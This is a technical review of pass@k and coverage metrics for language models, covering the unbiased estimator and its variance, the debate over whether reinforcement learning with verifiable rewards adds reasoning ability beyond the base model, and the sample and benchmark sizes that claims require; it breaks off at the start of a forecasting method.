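# Pass@k and coverage as evidence of latent capability in language models

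## What pass@k measures and what is inferred from it

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k outputs sampled from a language model for the same problem passes an automatic check. Researchers first used it to grade programs written by models, where a failed attempt does little harm and tests can identify an attempt that works. Since 2025, many have also treated it as evidence of latent capability, meaning a skill that a model has but seldom shows. On this interpretation, a model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts already has the skill, and later training that makes it succeed routinely brings out the skill without creating it. Much of the argument over what reinforcement learning adds to language models depends on whether this interpretation is right.

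### Sampling, checking and the formula

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore yield different outputs on different runs. Lowering the temperature setting concentrates the draw on the most likely tokens, which makes the outputs vary less. A truncation rule may also exclude unlikely tokens. For example, the common rule top-p, when set to 0.95, limits the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Greedy decoding involves no chance because it always takes the most likely token. The prompt, temperature, truncation rule and length limit make up the sampling protocol, and a pass@k figure describes a model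 under one such protocol.

On reasoning tasks, the model usually writes a chain of thought before its final answer, and a verifier then accepts or rejects the output. For mathematics problems, the verifier normally checks only the final answer against a reference, not the chain of thought. For programming problems, it runs the code against unit tests, and for formal proofs, a proof checker checks every step.

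Write p for the success probability, the chance that the verifier accepts one output from a given model on a given problem under a stated protocol. If the outputs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem with p = 0.01 has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems on which the model had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A benchmark of these three problems would have a pass@1 of 36%, a pass@10 of 63% and a pass@100 of 80%. About two thirds of the increase from pass@10 to pass@100 comes from the hardest problem, whose own pass@k rises from 5% to 39%, and none comes from the easiest. At large k, differences in the score come mostly from problems that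 a model rarely gets right.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier to train the model. In this literature, the base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. In GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, the training program samples a group of outputs for each problem and gives each a reward of 1 or 0. It then raises the probability of outputs that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If every output in a group fails, all the rewards equal the average and the problem contributes nothing to training. With groups of eight and p = 0.01, the probability that a group contains at least one success is only 7.7%, which is pass@8. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Flexibility Trap* that pass@k marks the upper limit of what RLVR can reach, since training cannot reinforce a solution that the model never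 samples.

### From a score for code to a measure of reasoning

The metric originally measured success within a search budget. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated pseudocode into working programs and allowed their system 100 compilations per problem. Searching within that budget raised the success rate from 25.6% to 44.7%. Chen and colleagues, who credit this work with the metric, objected that scores based on textual overlap with a reference solution cannot be used to identify correct programs that are written differently. They built HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and reported that their model Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

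Chen and colleagues explained that the larger figure is the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests choose the best of k samples. Users of an autocomplete tool have no such oracle, so the team also measured performance when samples were chosen without the tests. With 100 samples per problem, a further trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the team used the tests to choose a sample, and 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability. They treated a large k as a stand-in for a programmer's cycle of attempts and bug fixes. The same year, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) plotted solve rates for one guess against 100 guesses on grade-school math problems.

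*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) raised the budget to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sampled output solves. For coding tasks, the paper treats coverage as equivalent to pass@k. Coverage sometimes rose sharply with more samples, from 0.02% to 7.1% for Gemma-2B, a small model, on competitive programming problems, and from 0.27% to 57% for the still smaller Pythia-160M on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. But every model in the Pythia family stayed at zero on the programming problems after 10,000 samples. The paper's aim was still practical. It distinguishes coverage from precision, the ability to find the correct output among the wrong ones, and presents repeated sampling as a way to improve a cheap model's results when a verifier is available.

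By then, pass@k was also being used to investigate what a model contains, rather than to describe a way of using it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced GRPO, compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. Training improved the accuracy of a majority vote over k samples but left pass@k unchanged. The report tentatively concluded that training had made correct responses more likely among outputs the model could already produce, and had not enhanced its "fundamental capabilities".

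### The crossover

That use became prominent with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their main experiments compare four base models with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. The base models are Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1 at 8 billion, and the test problems come from six mathematics benchmarks. Both models in each pair used temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, a limit of 16,384 tokens per output and the same prompt, without worked examples. They generated 128 outputs per problem on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on two small competition sets, AIME24 and AMC23. On another benchmark, Olympiad, the Qwen models generated 128 and the LLaMA models 1,024. The paper also compares models on code and visual problems.

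The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up as k grew and overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. This reversal is called the crossover. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two trained models with especially strong results on AIME24 started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, which still overtook them.

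A toy case shows how such curves can cross. Suppose a base model has p = 0.05 on each of two problems, and RLVR raises p to 0.9 on one and lowers it to 0 on the other. At k = 1, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 5%. The base model leads from k = 14 onward, and at k = 128 it scores almost 100%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training to track how both ends of the pass@k curve changed over time. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level math problems. They tested the model on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, which they did not use in training.

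| Training step | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Over the whole run, the Omni-MATH test score nearly triples at k = 1 and falls by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, at k = 256. By step 150, the model has made most of its gain in pass@1 and lost less than a point of pass@256, and its pass@256 on MATH500 is above the base model's. Most of the loss comes later, while pass@1 climbs from 26.1 to 42.5 on the training problems and barely moves on the test problems, which looks like overfitting. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues along these lines that a fall in pass@256 may be a side effect of training too long,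 and so cannot show that the model gained no reasoning ability. The choice of algorithm also matters a little. In the same study, six RLVR algorithms ended between 67.0 and 69.7 on the Omni-MATH test set at k = 256, and three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model.

Yue and colleagues use pass@k because the usual scores can miss problems that a model is able to solve. Greedy accuracy, or the average over a few samples, reflects typical behaviour and may understate a model that fails a hard problem in a few attempts but would solve it with more. Best-of-N, in which a scoring model picks one of N outputs, and majority voting, which takes the most common answer, can both pass over a correct output. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest improvement from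 voting or a scoring model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

This is a good reason to test what a model can generate separately from how well something selects among its outputs, but a weaker reason to call the difference reasoning capacity. When a majority vote misses a correct answer among the samples, the model has given some wrong answer at least as often, so it is reasonable to doubt whether the model can solve the problem.

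The stronger reading has nonetheless spread. NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine learning conference, named *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* a runner-up for its best-paper award, and the selection committee wrote that RLVR "optimizes within, rather than beyond, the base distribution". *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) adopts the reading in its terminology, calling pass@1 "accuracy" and pass@k "capability". *The Flexibility Trap* calls pass@k a standard measure of reasoning potential, and *AGPO* (2026), which applies RLVR to search advertising at the retailer JD, repeats the case against greedy accuracy, best-of-N and voting almost in full. The original team was more careful on the project page, where they deny claiming that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its base and allow that larger models and more data might change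 the result. The paper's abstract, however, describes the trained models' reasoning abilities as "bounded by the base model".

The crossover occurs for particular models under particular protocols. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* trained two smaller Qwen models and found that the curves converged by k = 256 without a clear reversal. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised pass@k at every budget from 8 to 64 on a coding benchmark, for models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The most careful re-examination is by Yang (2026), who tested in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* whether the observed crossings exceed what sampling noise could produce. Yang re-ran the four main pairs of Yue and colleagues on a different set of 1,000 problems. All four curves crossed, but in three cases the data did not support a real reversal, and the fourth passed the test only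 narrowly. On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models of 1.5 billion parameters showed real crossovers and two of 7 billion did not. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that researchers are divided over whether RLVR shrinks or expands what a model can do.

### The inference and its five premises

Even if a crossover is real, drawing a conclusion about skills from it requires further assumptions. In the study of tests, validity is the question of whether a score supports a given interpretation. For example, an intelligence test can give very repeatable results and still leave open whether they reveal general ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this idea from psychology to machine learning. They argue that a benchmark score supports a substantial conclusion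 only together with further assumptions, so researchers should state the conclusion, list the conditions it needs, look for evidence on each, and narrow the conclusion where the evidence is thin.

The evidence is that, at large k, the base model's pass@k is high and the trained model's is no higher. It takes five premises to conclude from these scores that the base model already has the skill and that RLVR has only made the skill show more often.

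1. The reported figure is a good estimate. Researchers see a finite number of outputs on a finite number of problems, and estimate pass@k from them with a formula that Chen and colleagues supplied. The comparison also depends on the protocol. If a length limit cuts off the base model's outputs more often than the trained model's, it can create or hide a crossover.

2. The accepted answers were not guesses. A verifier that compares final answers will accept a lucky number, and more samples mean more chances of luck. Yue and colleagues filtered out easily guessed problems in one check, and they point to their coding results, since a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by accident.

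3. The reasoning behind the accepted answers is sound. A chain of thought can contain errors and still end in the right answer without anything one would call a guess. On small samples of the hardest problems, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought by hand.

4. The totals reflect which problems each model solves. Two models can both solve 60% of a benchmark and differ on many of the problems. The claim that a base model has some skill can do without this premise, but the claim that RLVR adds nothing cannot, because a trained model with lower coverage may still solve problems that its base model never does.

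5. A success at a feasible budget shows a skill and not merely a probability above zero. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives every possible output some probability, however small, would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Unlimited sampling therefore cannot separate an able model from random typing.

Yue and colleagues defend the fifth premise by comparing their base models with random guessing. Picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 would produce a particular 200-token solution less than once in 10^895 attempts, whereas their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024. On the project page, they apply the same standard to four AIME24 problems that the AceReason model had solved within 64 samples and its base model had not. The base model solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. If its true success rate on the last problem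 is one in 5,120, its pass@64 on that problem is about 1.2%.

The team counts all four problems as within the base model's potential. They draw the line at what training can find. By drawing millions of samples, reinforcement learning might find a solution with a probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000, but it almost certainly would not find one with a probability of one in ten billion. This criterion is a sensible guide to what further training could reinforce, but using it to define skill has an odd consequence. A feasible budget depends on the price of computing, so an unchanged model would acquire new skills whenever sampling became cheaper.

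## The unbiased estimator and its variance

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k contains the success probability p, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can only draw some outputs for each problem and count how many the verifier accepts. Kulal and colleagues did this in the simplest way: they drew k outputs and marked the problem as solved if any of them passed. That estimate is correct on average, but for a single problem it can only be 0 or 1, so it varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues reduced the variation by drawing a larger pool. From n outputs, of which the verifier accepts c, they estimate pass@k for one problem as

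1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and equals zero when b is larger than a. They drew 200 outputs per problem and used the same pool for every k up to 100.

### Why the estimator is correct on average

There are C(n, k) ways to pick a group of k outputs from the pool. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain no success, because all their members come from the n − c failures. The estimator is therefore the share of groups that contain at least one success.

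Before the outputs are sampled, each group is a set of k independent attempts, so the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. This probability is the same for every group, so it is also the expected share of groups that fail completely. The estimator's expected value is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, the quantity it is meant to estimate. The groups overlap, so their results are correlated, but correlation does not affect the expected value of an average. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove the result this way in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Chen and colleagues prove it by summing over all possible values of c.

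An unbiased estimate of pass@k requires n to be at least k, whatever formula is used. Walder and Karkhanis cite Andrey Kolmogorov's theorem that a function of p can be estimated without bias from n independent yes-or-no outcomes only if it is a polynomial in p of degree n or less. Pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so an estimate of pass@256 from 128 outputs must either be biased or rely on additional assumptions about p.

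Putting the observed success rate c/n into the original formula gives the "plug-in" estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which is too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − x)^k is concave, meaning it flattens as x rises, so an observed rate that is too high by some amount raises the estimate less than a rate that is too low by the same amount lowers it.

Take n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5. Of the 252 groups of five, 56 contain only failures, so the unbiased estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. The plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672. If p really is 0.2, then 0.672 is the true pass@5, and on this particular draw the plug-in estimate happens to be the better one. The bias appears only over repeated draws:

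| Accepted outputs, c | Chance of this c if p = 0.2 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate of pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 1.000 | 0.989 or more |
| Average over all draws | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

The plug-in estimate is equivalent to drawing k outputs from the pool with replacement. It underestimates pass@k because the same failure can be drawn several times in place of a fresh attempt. Chen and colleagues found that some of this error remains even when n is more than five times k. Because the error shrinks as n grows, a model can appear to improve merely because more outputs were drawn from it. The error is close to zero on problems that a model almost always or never solves, and largest on those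 it solves occasionally, so it would lower the score of a base model with many rare successes more than that of a trained model with few.

Evaluators also have to estimate pass@k for each problem before averaging, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. For the three Codex problems described earlier, putting the average success rate of 36% into the formula would give a pass@10 of 99% instead of 63%.

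### Computing the estimate

The binomial coefficients become unmanageable for large pools. With n = 1,024 and k = 512, C(n, k) is about 4 × 10^306, close to the largest number that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can hold. Chen and colleagues therefore cancel the common factors and multiply what remains term by term:

pass@k estimate = 1 − (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n).

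The product has one factor for each accepted output and equals the chance that a random group of k outputs contains none of them. In the example above, it is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10) = 0.222. If fewer than k outputs failed, every group contains an accepted output, so the estimate is 1.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an equivalent version of the estimator that adds logarithms instead of multiplying. Its worked example has 50 successes in 200 outputs and gives a pass@10 of about 0.94. This matches the plug-in value of 0.944, whereas the unbiased estimate is 0.948. The difference is small with a pool twenty times as large as k.

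### How noisy the estimate is

An estimator that is correct on average can still be far off in a particular run. Milletarì and Kundu derive its exact variance for one problem. Write q for the failure probability, 1 − p, and pick two groups of k at random from the pool. Let w(r) be the probability that they have exactly r outputs in common. Then

variance = the sum over r from 1 to k of w(r) × (q^(2k − r) − q^(2k)).

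Two groups that share r outputs contain 2k − r different ones, and both groups fail only if all of those fail. Groups with no outputs in common are independent and add nothing to the variance, so all of the variance comes from overlap. Two random groups share k²/n outputs on average, so a larger pool reduces the overlap.

When n = k, there is only one possible group, so the estimate is 1 with probability pass@k and 0 otherwise, the same 0-or-1 result that Kulal and colleagues recorded. Its variance is q^k × (1 − q^k). For example, a problem with p = 0.0054 has a pass@128 of 50%. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.5 with 128 outputs, about 0.32 with 256, 0.22 with 512 and 0.15 with 1,024. On a benchmark with ten such problems and twenty others whose outcome is certain, the standard error of the pass@128 score would be 5.3 percentage points with 128 outputs per problem and 1.6 points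 with 1,024.

This matters for the crossover because Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k on each curve. They use the estimator of Chen and colleagues and describe it as having low variance for every k up to n, but at the right-hand end of each curve it has only one subset of k outputs to average over. On AIME24, their pass@128 benefits from a pool of 1,024 outputs per problem, while their pass@1,024 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once. The 32-billion-parameter base model's 9-point lead on Minerva also comes from the end of a curve. The end is the noisiest point for problems that a model solves about once in n attempts, and those problems decide the comparison at large k.

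This noise is not visible in a plot of pass@k against k. For any fixed c, the estimate rises smoothly with k, so a curve computed from one pool looks smooth even if the pool contains few outputs. An unlucky draw shifts a whole stretch of the curve together rather than causing visible jumps.

Drawing more outputs than the largest k reduces the variance, but there is no agreement on how many more to draw. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, concludes that a pool of two to four times k is stable enough. One reason it gives is that p is often exactly zero on hard benchmarks, which keeps the real variance below the worst case. That is reasonable for a benchmark average, but a claim about rare successes depends on problems where p is small but not zero. On the problem above, the estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.32 with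 a pool of twice k.

For large pools, Walder and Karkhanis approximate the variance more simply as k²p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)/n. In the example, this is close to the exact value at n = 1,024 but gives 0.17 at n = 128, where the true variance is 0.25. *MaP* (2025), a framework for evaluating models during pre-training, uses a similar approximation and concludes that pass@k has a drastically lower variance than a single attempt. This does not hold for hard problems at large k. A single attempt at the example problem has a variance of 0.005, while the pass@128 estimate has a variance of 0.023 even with 1,024 outputs, because small changes in a tiny p produce large changes in pass@128.

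In practice, p is unknown, so researchers substitute c/n for it in the variance formula, which gives a standard error of zero when no output passes. Error estimates can still change how researchers interpret a comparison. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on 507 simulated business tasks. The trained version was clearly better at k = 1, but the difference was within the margin of error at k = 5, and the two were almost indistinguishable at k = 20.

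### What counts as an attempt

The formula for pass@k and its estimator assume that the attempts are independent and have the same p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirm in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the failure rate on individual problems falls exponentially with k, as these assumptions imply. If the curves come from the estimator of Chen and colleagues, this is weak evidence of independence, because that estimator uses only n and c and so produces nearly the same shape whether or not the outputs influenced one another.

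Attempts are independent when a program repeatedly sends the same prompt to a fixed model, with fresh random draws and no shared memory, but not when they share intermediate work. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches for each of 75 programming problems, then generate 25 programs from each sketch. Programs based on the same sketch tended to succeed or fail together, with each sketch's success rate moving towards 0% or 100%. Treating the 125 programs for a problem as independent attempts would greatly overstate the evidence, since most of the random variation comes from the five sketches. It would also, on average, underestimate pass@k for a procedure that writes a new sketch for every attempt.

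A more basic mistake is to count something other than attempts. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) complain in *Beyond Pass@k* that evaluations of coding agents use the number of unit tests as n and the number of passed tests as c. Suppose one agent submits a program that passes 4 of 10 tests, and another submits a program that passes 2 of 5. Both pass 40% of their tests, and neither has solved its task. With k = 5, the misused formula gives the first agent 0.976 and the second 1.000. Counted correctly, each agent has one attempt and no successes, which is too little data to estimate pass@5.

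Jiang and colleagues measured the error on three simulated agents. Counting full attempts lowered the agents' scores from 0.96–0.98 to 0–0.13. They also ran a real coding agent once on each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The agent passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests per task but fully solved only one of the five tasks. The estimator needs a yes-or-no verdict on each complete attempt. For graded scores, Walder and Karkhanis replace pass@k with the expected best score among k attempts.

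### How the protocol moves the curve

Because p depends on both the model and the sampling protocol, changing the temperature, the prompt or the token limit can move the whole curve even if the model stays the same.

The best sampling temperature rises with k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature produces more varied outputs, which helps when a single success is enough. More elaborate sampling procedures can have larger effects. PlanSearch, developed by Wang and colleagues, prompts a model for observations about a problem and combines them into different plans before writing code. Without further training, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass@200 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, to 77.0%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary repeated sampling.

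Even the agent's name in the prompt may affect pass@k. Jiang and colleagues ran the same Claude model under two agent names in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a task. With eight attempts at each of ten tasks, its pass@5 was 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other. Ten tasks are too few to establish the size of this effect, but the gap is larger than many that researchers report between base and trained models.

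Yue and colleagues tested a range of temperatures to see whether temperature could explain their crossover. Above 1.0, the base model performed worse and its text became less coherent, while the trained model remained fairly stable. They chose 0.6 for the main experiments because both models performed well there.

Yue and colleagues then tested whether lower entropy explains the narrowing. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning usually lowers it, so the trained model produces less varied outputs at the same temperature. They raised the temperature of a trained 7-billion-parameter model until its entropy roughly matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. On AMC23, this took a temperature of 0.9 and raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.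 They conclude that lower entropy explains part of the narrowing but not all of it.

This makes a simple temperature effect unlikely for that pair of models, but the protocol could still have other effects. Two models with the same average entropy can vary their outputs at different points in a solution, and changing the wording is less likely to produce a new answer than changing the method.

The shared prompt probably worked against the base model. It came from the trained model's reinforcement learning, and Yue and colleagues report that base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text when prompted without worked examples. Suppose a base model finds the right answer to a hard problem in 1% of attempts but formats it readably in only a fifth of those. Its measured p is 0.002 and its pass@128 is 23%. With reliable formatting, pass@128 would be 72%. A better prompt for the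 base model could therefore raise its curve at large k, which would strengthen the crossover. It would also shrink the trained model's lead at k = 1, part of which may come from learning to format answers.

A token limit lowers p whenever it cuts off a solution that would have succeeded. A base model's pass@k is also a less direct measure of what reinforcement learning could find when training and testing use different sampling settings. In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with a limit of 8,192 tokens, while their standard test protocol used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. A problem's success probability in the test can therefore differ from its success probability in training, which determined whether training ever found a solution to reward.

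## How many samples and problems a claim needs

Even under a fixed protocol, chance affects a pass@k score. Drawing few samples per problem leaves each success probability uncertain, and using few problems makes it hard to tell how the model would perform on others of the same kind. Drawing more samples does little to make up for having few problems, and adding problems cannot reveal successes too rare to appear in the number of samples chosen for each problem.

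### Problems with no observed success

Claims about a model's limits usually rest on problems that it failed in every attempt. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, since any larger p would make such a run of failures even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

| Samples, n | Upper bound on p after no success | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.001 |
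|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.17 | 1.6% |
| 128 | 0.023 | 12% |
| 1,024 | 0.0029 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | over 99.99% |

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.001 per sample, it needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success. After 1,024 failures, p could be zero, or it could be as high as 0.0029 at 95% confidence, in which case pass@8192 would be 1 − 0.05^8, or almost exactly 1. AceReason's base model first solved one AIME24 problem after 5,120 samples, so an evaluation that stopped at 1,024 would have listed that problem as unsolvable.

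The bound applies to one problem at a time. Among 20 unsolved problems, a few may have success rates above the bound and have gone unsolved by chance. Being 95% confident about all 20 at once requires replacing 0.05 with 0.05/20, which doubles the bound to about 6/n.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,096 or 8,192 outputs per problem for most of their mathematics comparisons and up to 16,384 for some generated reasoning puzzles. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the base model solved 12% on a single attempt and the trained model 96%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. Some other comparisons used only 256 samples per problem, so a problem with no successes could still have a success probability of 0.012 per attempt.

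If the verifier is sound, one success proves that a problem's per-sample success probability, p, is above zero, but no number of failures proves that p is zero. Ye (2026) extends this to whole benchmarks in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. The data give a useful lower bound on the share of problems that a model could ever solve, but the upper bound stays close to 100% as long as some problems remain unsolved. The share of problems with p of at least 0.5 is much easier to estimate, and a moderate number of samples gives close lower and upper bounds.

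Showing that a base model can solve a problem is therefore easier than showing that a trained model no longer can. Researchers can make the second claim testable by stating it as an upper limit on the trained model's success probability p, such as p < 0.003.

### How far a small benchmark generalises

Suppose a model solves 24 of 30 AIME problems, a coverage of 80%. If the problems are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, about 14 points, from 66% to 94%. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 250 problems.

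Sampling more outputs removes only part of this uncertainty. Suppose that, at k = 128, the model is certain to solve 19 of the 30 problems, certain to fail one, and has an even chance of solving each of the other ten. The interval is ±14 points with 128 outputs per problem, and would still be ±10 points with unlimited outputs, because another exam might have a different mix of problems.

How much of this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. Ye distinguishes claims about the problems on a fixed benchmark from claims about the population those problems represent. If the claim is only that one model beats another on AIME24, the choice of problems is not a source of error. Whether RLVR narrows what models can do is usually a question about the population. Ye cites Zhou and colleagues, who found that for repeated runs of code evaluations, an interval that treated every run as an independent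 observation was about twice as wide as needed for the benchmark's own problems, but only about half as wide as needed for new ones.

*WordPolo* (2026), a benchmark of word puzzles, shows how misleading a score on a small problem set can be. A version of Qwen 3 solved 36% of 50 puzzles, with a 95% interval of 24% to 50%, but only 18% of a larger set of 1,500. The other three models' scores on the larger set fell within their intervals from the smaller one.

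When two models attempt the same problems, a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each problem, is more precise. Suppose a base model solves 24 of 30 problems and the trained model solves 21. Both solve 20, the base model alone solves four, and the trained model alone solves one. Treating the two scores as independent gives a difference of 10 points with a margin of ±22. Pairing reduces the margin to ±14 because the 25 problems on which the models agree add very little variance.

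McNemar's test uses only the five problems that one model solved and the other didn't. If each were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time, and a five-to-nothing split 6.25% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, a model must lead by at least six problems to pass the exact version of this test, which is 20 percentage points on a 30-problem exam.

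In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), for example, a base model solved 22 problems from AIME24 and AIME25 within 16 samples per problem, and its trained version solved 25. A lead of three problems is too small to pass the test, whichever problems each model solved. Accuracy on individual problems was more informative. RL-REPLACE, a modified system, had higher accuracy than the base model on 26 problems and lower accuracy on four, a split that would almost never arise by chance. Its accuracy was higher than the trained model's on 11 problems and lower on 13.

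A larger benchmark can support claims about smaller differences. In the training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 on 821 Omni-MATH problems fell by 5.2 points. The margin of error for that difference is ±4.6 points if the two scores are treated as unpaired, and pairing would normally reduce it. The choice of problems is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, although another training run might have ended differently.

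Bootstrapping by problem extends the paired approach to scores that have no simple variance formula. From a benchmark of 30 problems, a program draws 30 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the outputs from both models for each problem drawn. It recomputes the difference in pass@k, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* used 10,000 repetitions for most of its intervals. Drawing individual outputs would treat 30 problems with 1,024 outputs each as 30,720 independent observations and leave out the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

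The bootstrap cannot add variation that is missing from the data. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) compared pass@k with a stricter score that also judges the reasoning. For one model, the two scores were identical on every benchmark, so every redraw gave a difference of zero and the interval shrank to a single point. The paper warns against treating this as certainty. The zero-success formula, with n as the number of problems, gives a better answer. If none of 30 problems shows a difference, the true share of problems with a difference could still be as high as 9.5%.

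Bootstrapping does not correct the bias in an estimate. Ye tested the common practice of bootstrapping plug-in estimates by problem. In 41 of 135 simulated settings, the resulting intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

### Extrapolating beyond the sampling budget

When k is larger than the number of samples per problem, the unbiased estimator cannot be used, so researchers have to model how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies across the benchmark. The chance of failing all k attempts falls exponentially with k on any single problem, but the average over a benchmark usually falls much more slowly. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and probably hasn't solved those with p well below it. Average failure at large k therefore depends on how many problems have a p close to zero.

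The beta distribution is a convenient model of this variation. Its density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and a smaller a puts more problems near p = 0. Averaging (1 − p)^k over it gives

average failure = Γ(a + b) × Γ(b + k) / (Γ(b) × Γ(a + b + k)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, this is close to a constant times k^(−a), a power law. With a = b = 0.5, average failure is 5.6% at k = 100 and 0.56% at k = 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in samples reduces failure tenfold. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the link holds in both directions and for other distributions too. Failure follows a power law with exponent a if, and only if, the density near zero behaves like p^(a − 1). When every problem is solvable within the budget, as in one case they examined, failure falls faster than any power law.

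Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted a beta model to the curves of Brown and colleagues and found exponents of around 0.35. With that exponent, halving the failure rate takes about seven times as many samples. The model also includes a ceiling below 100%, so it assumes that some problems are never solved. Levi then tried a different model, in which every problem has the same success probability p but repeated attempts become less and less independent, and it also fitted the curves well at large k. Since two different mechanisms fit the same curves, a good fit is weak evidence for either.

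*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), on spending a fixed sampling budget, shows that if problems' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, those of the problems still unsolved after n rounds follow the same distribution with b replaced by b + n. With a = 0.35 and n = 1,024, the unsolved problems' success probabilities average about 0.0003, a tenth of the zero-success bound. The model also predicts that 8,192 more attempts at each of these problems would solve about 54% of them. If coverage has a ceiling, the figure is lower, and we can't tell from the 1,024 failures whether it has one.

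Schaeffer and colleagues turn this reasoning into a forecasting method:

1. Sample every problem n times and count the successes.
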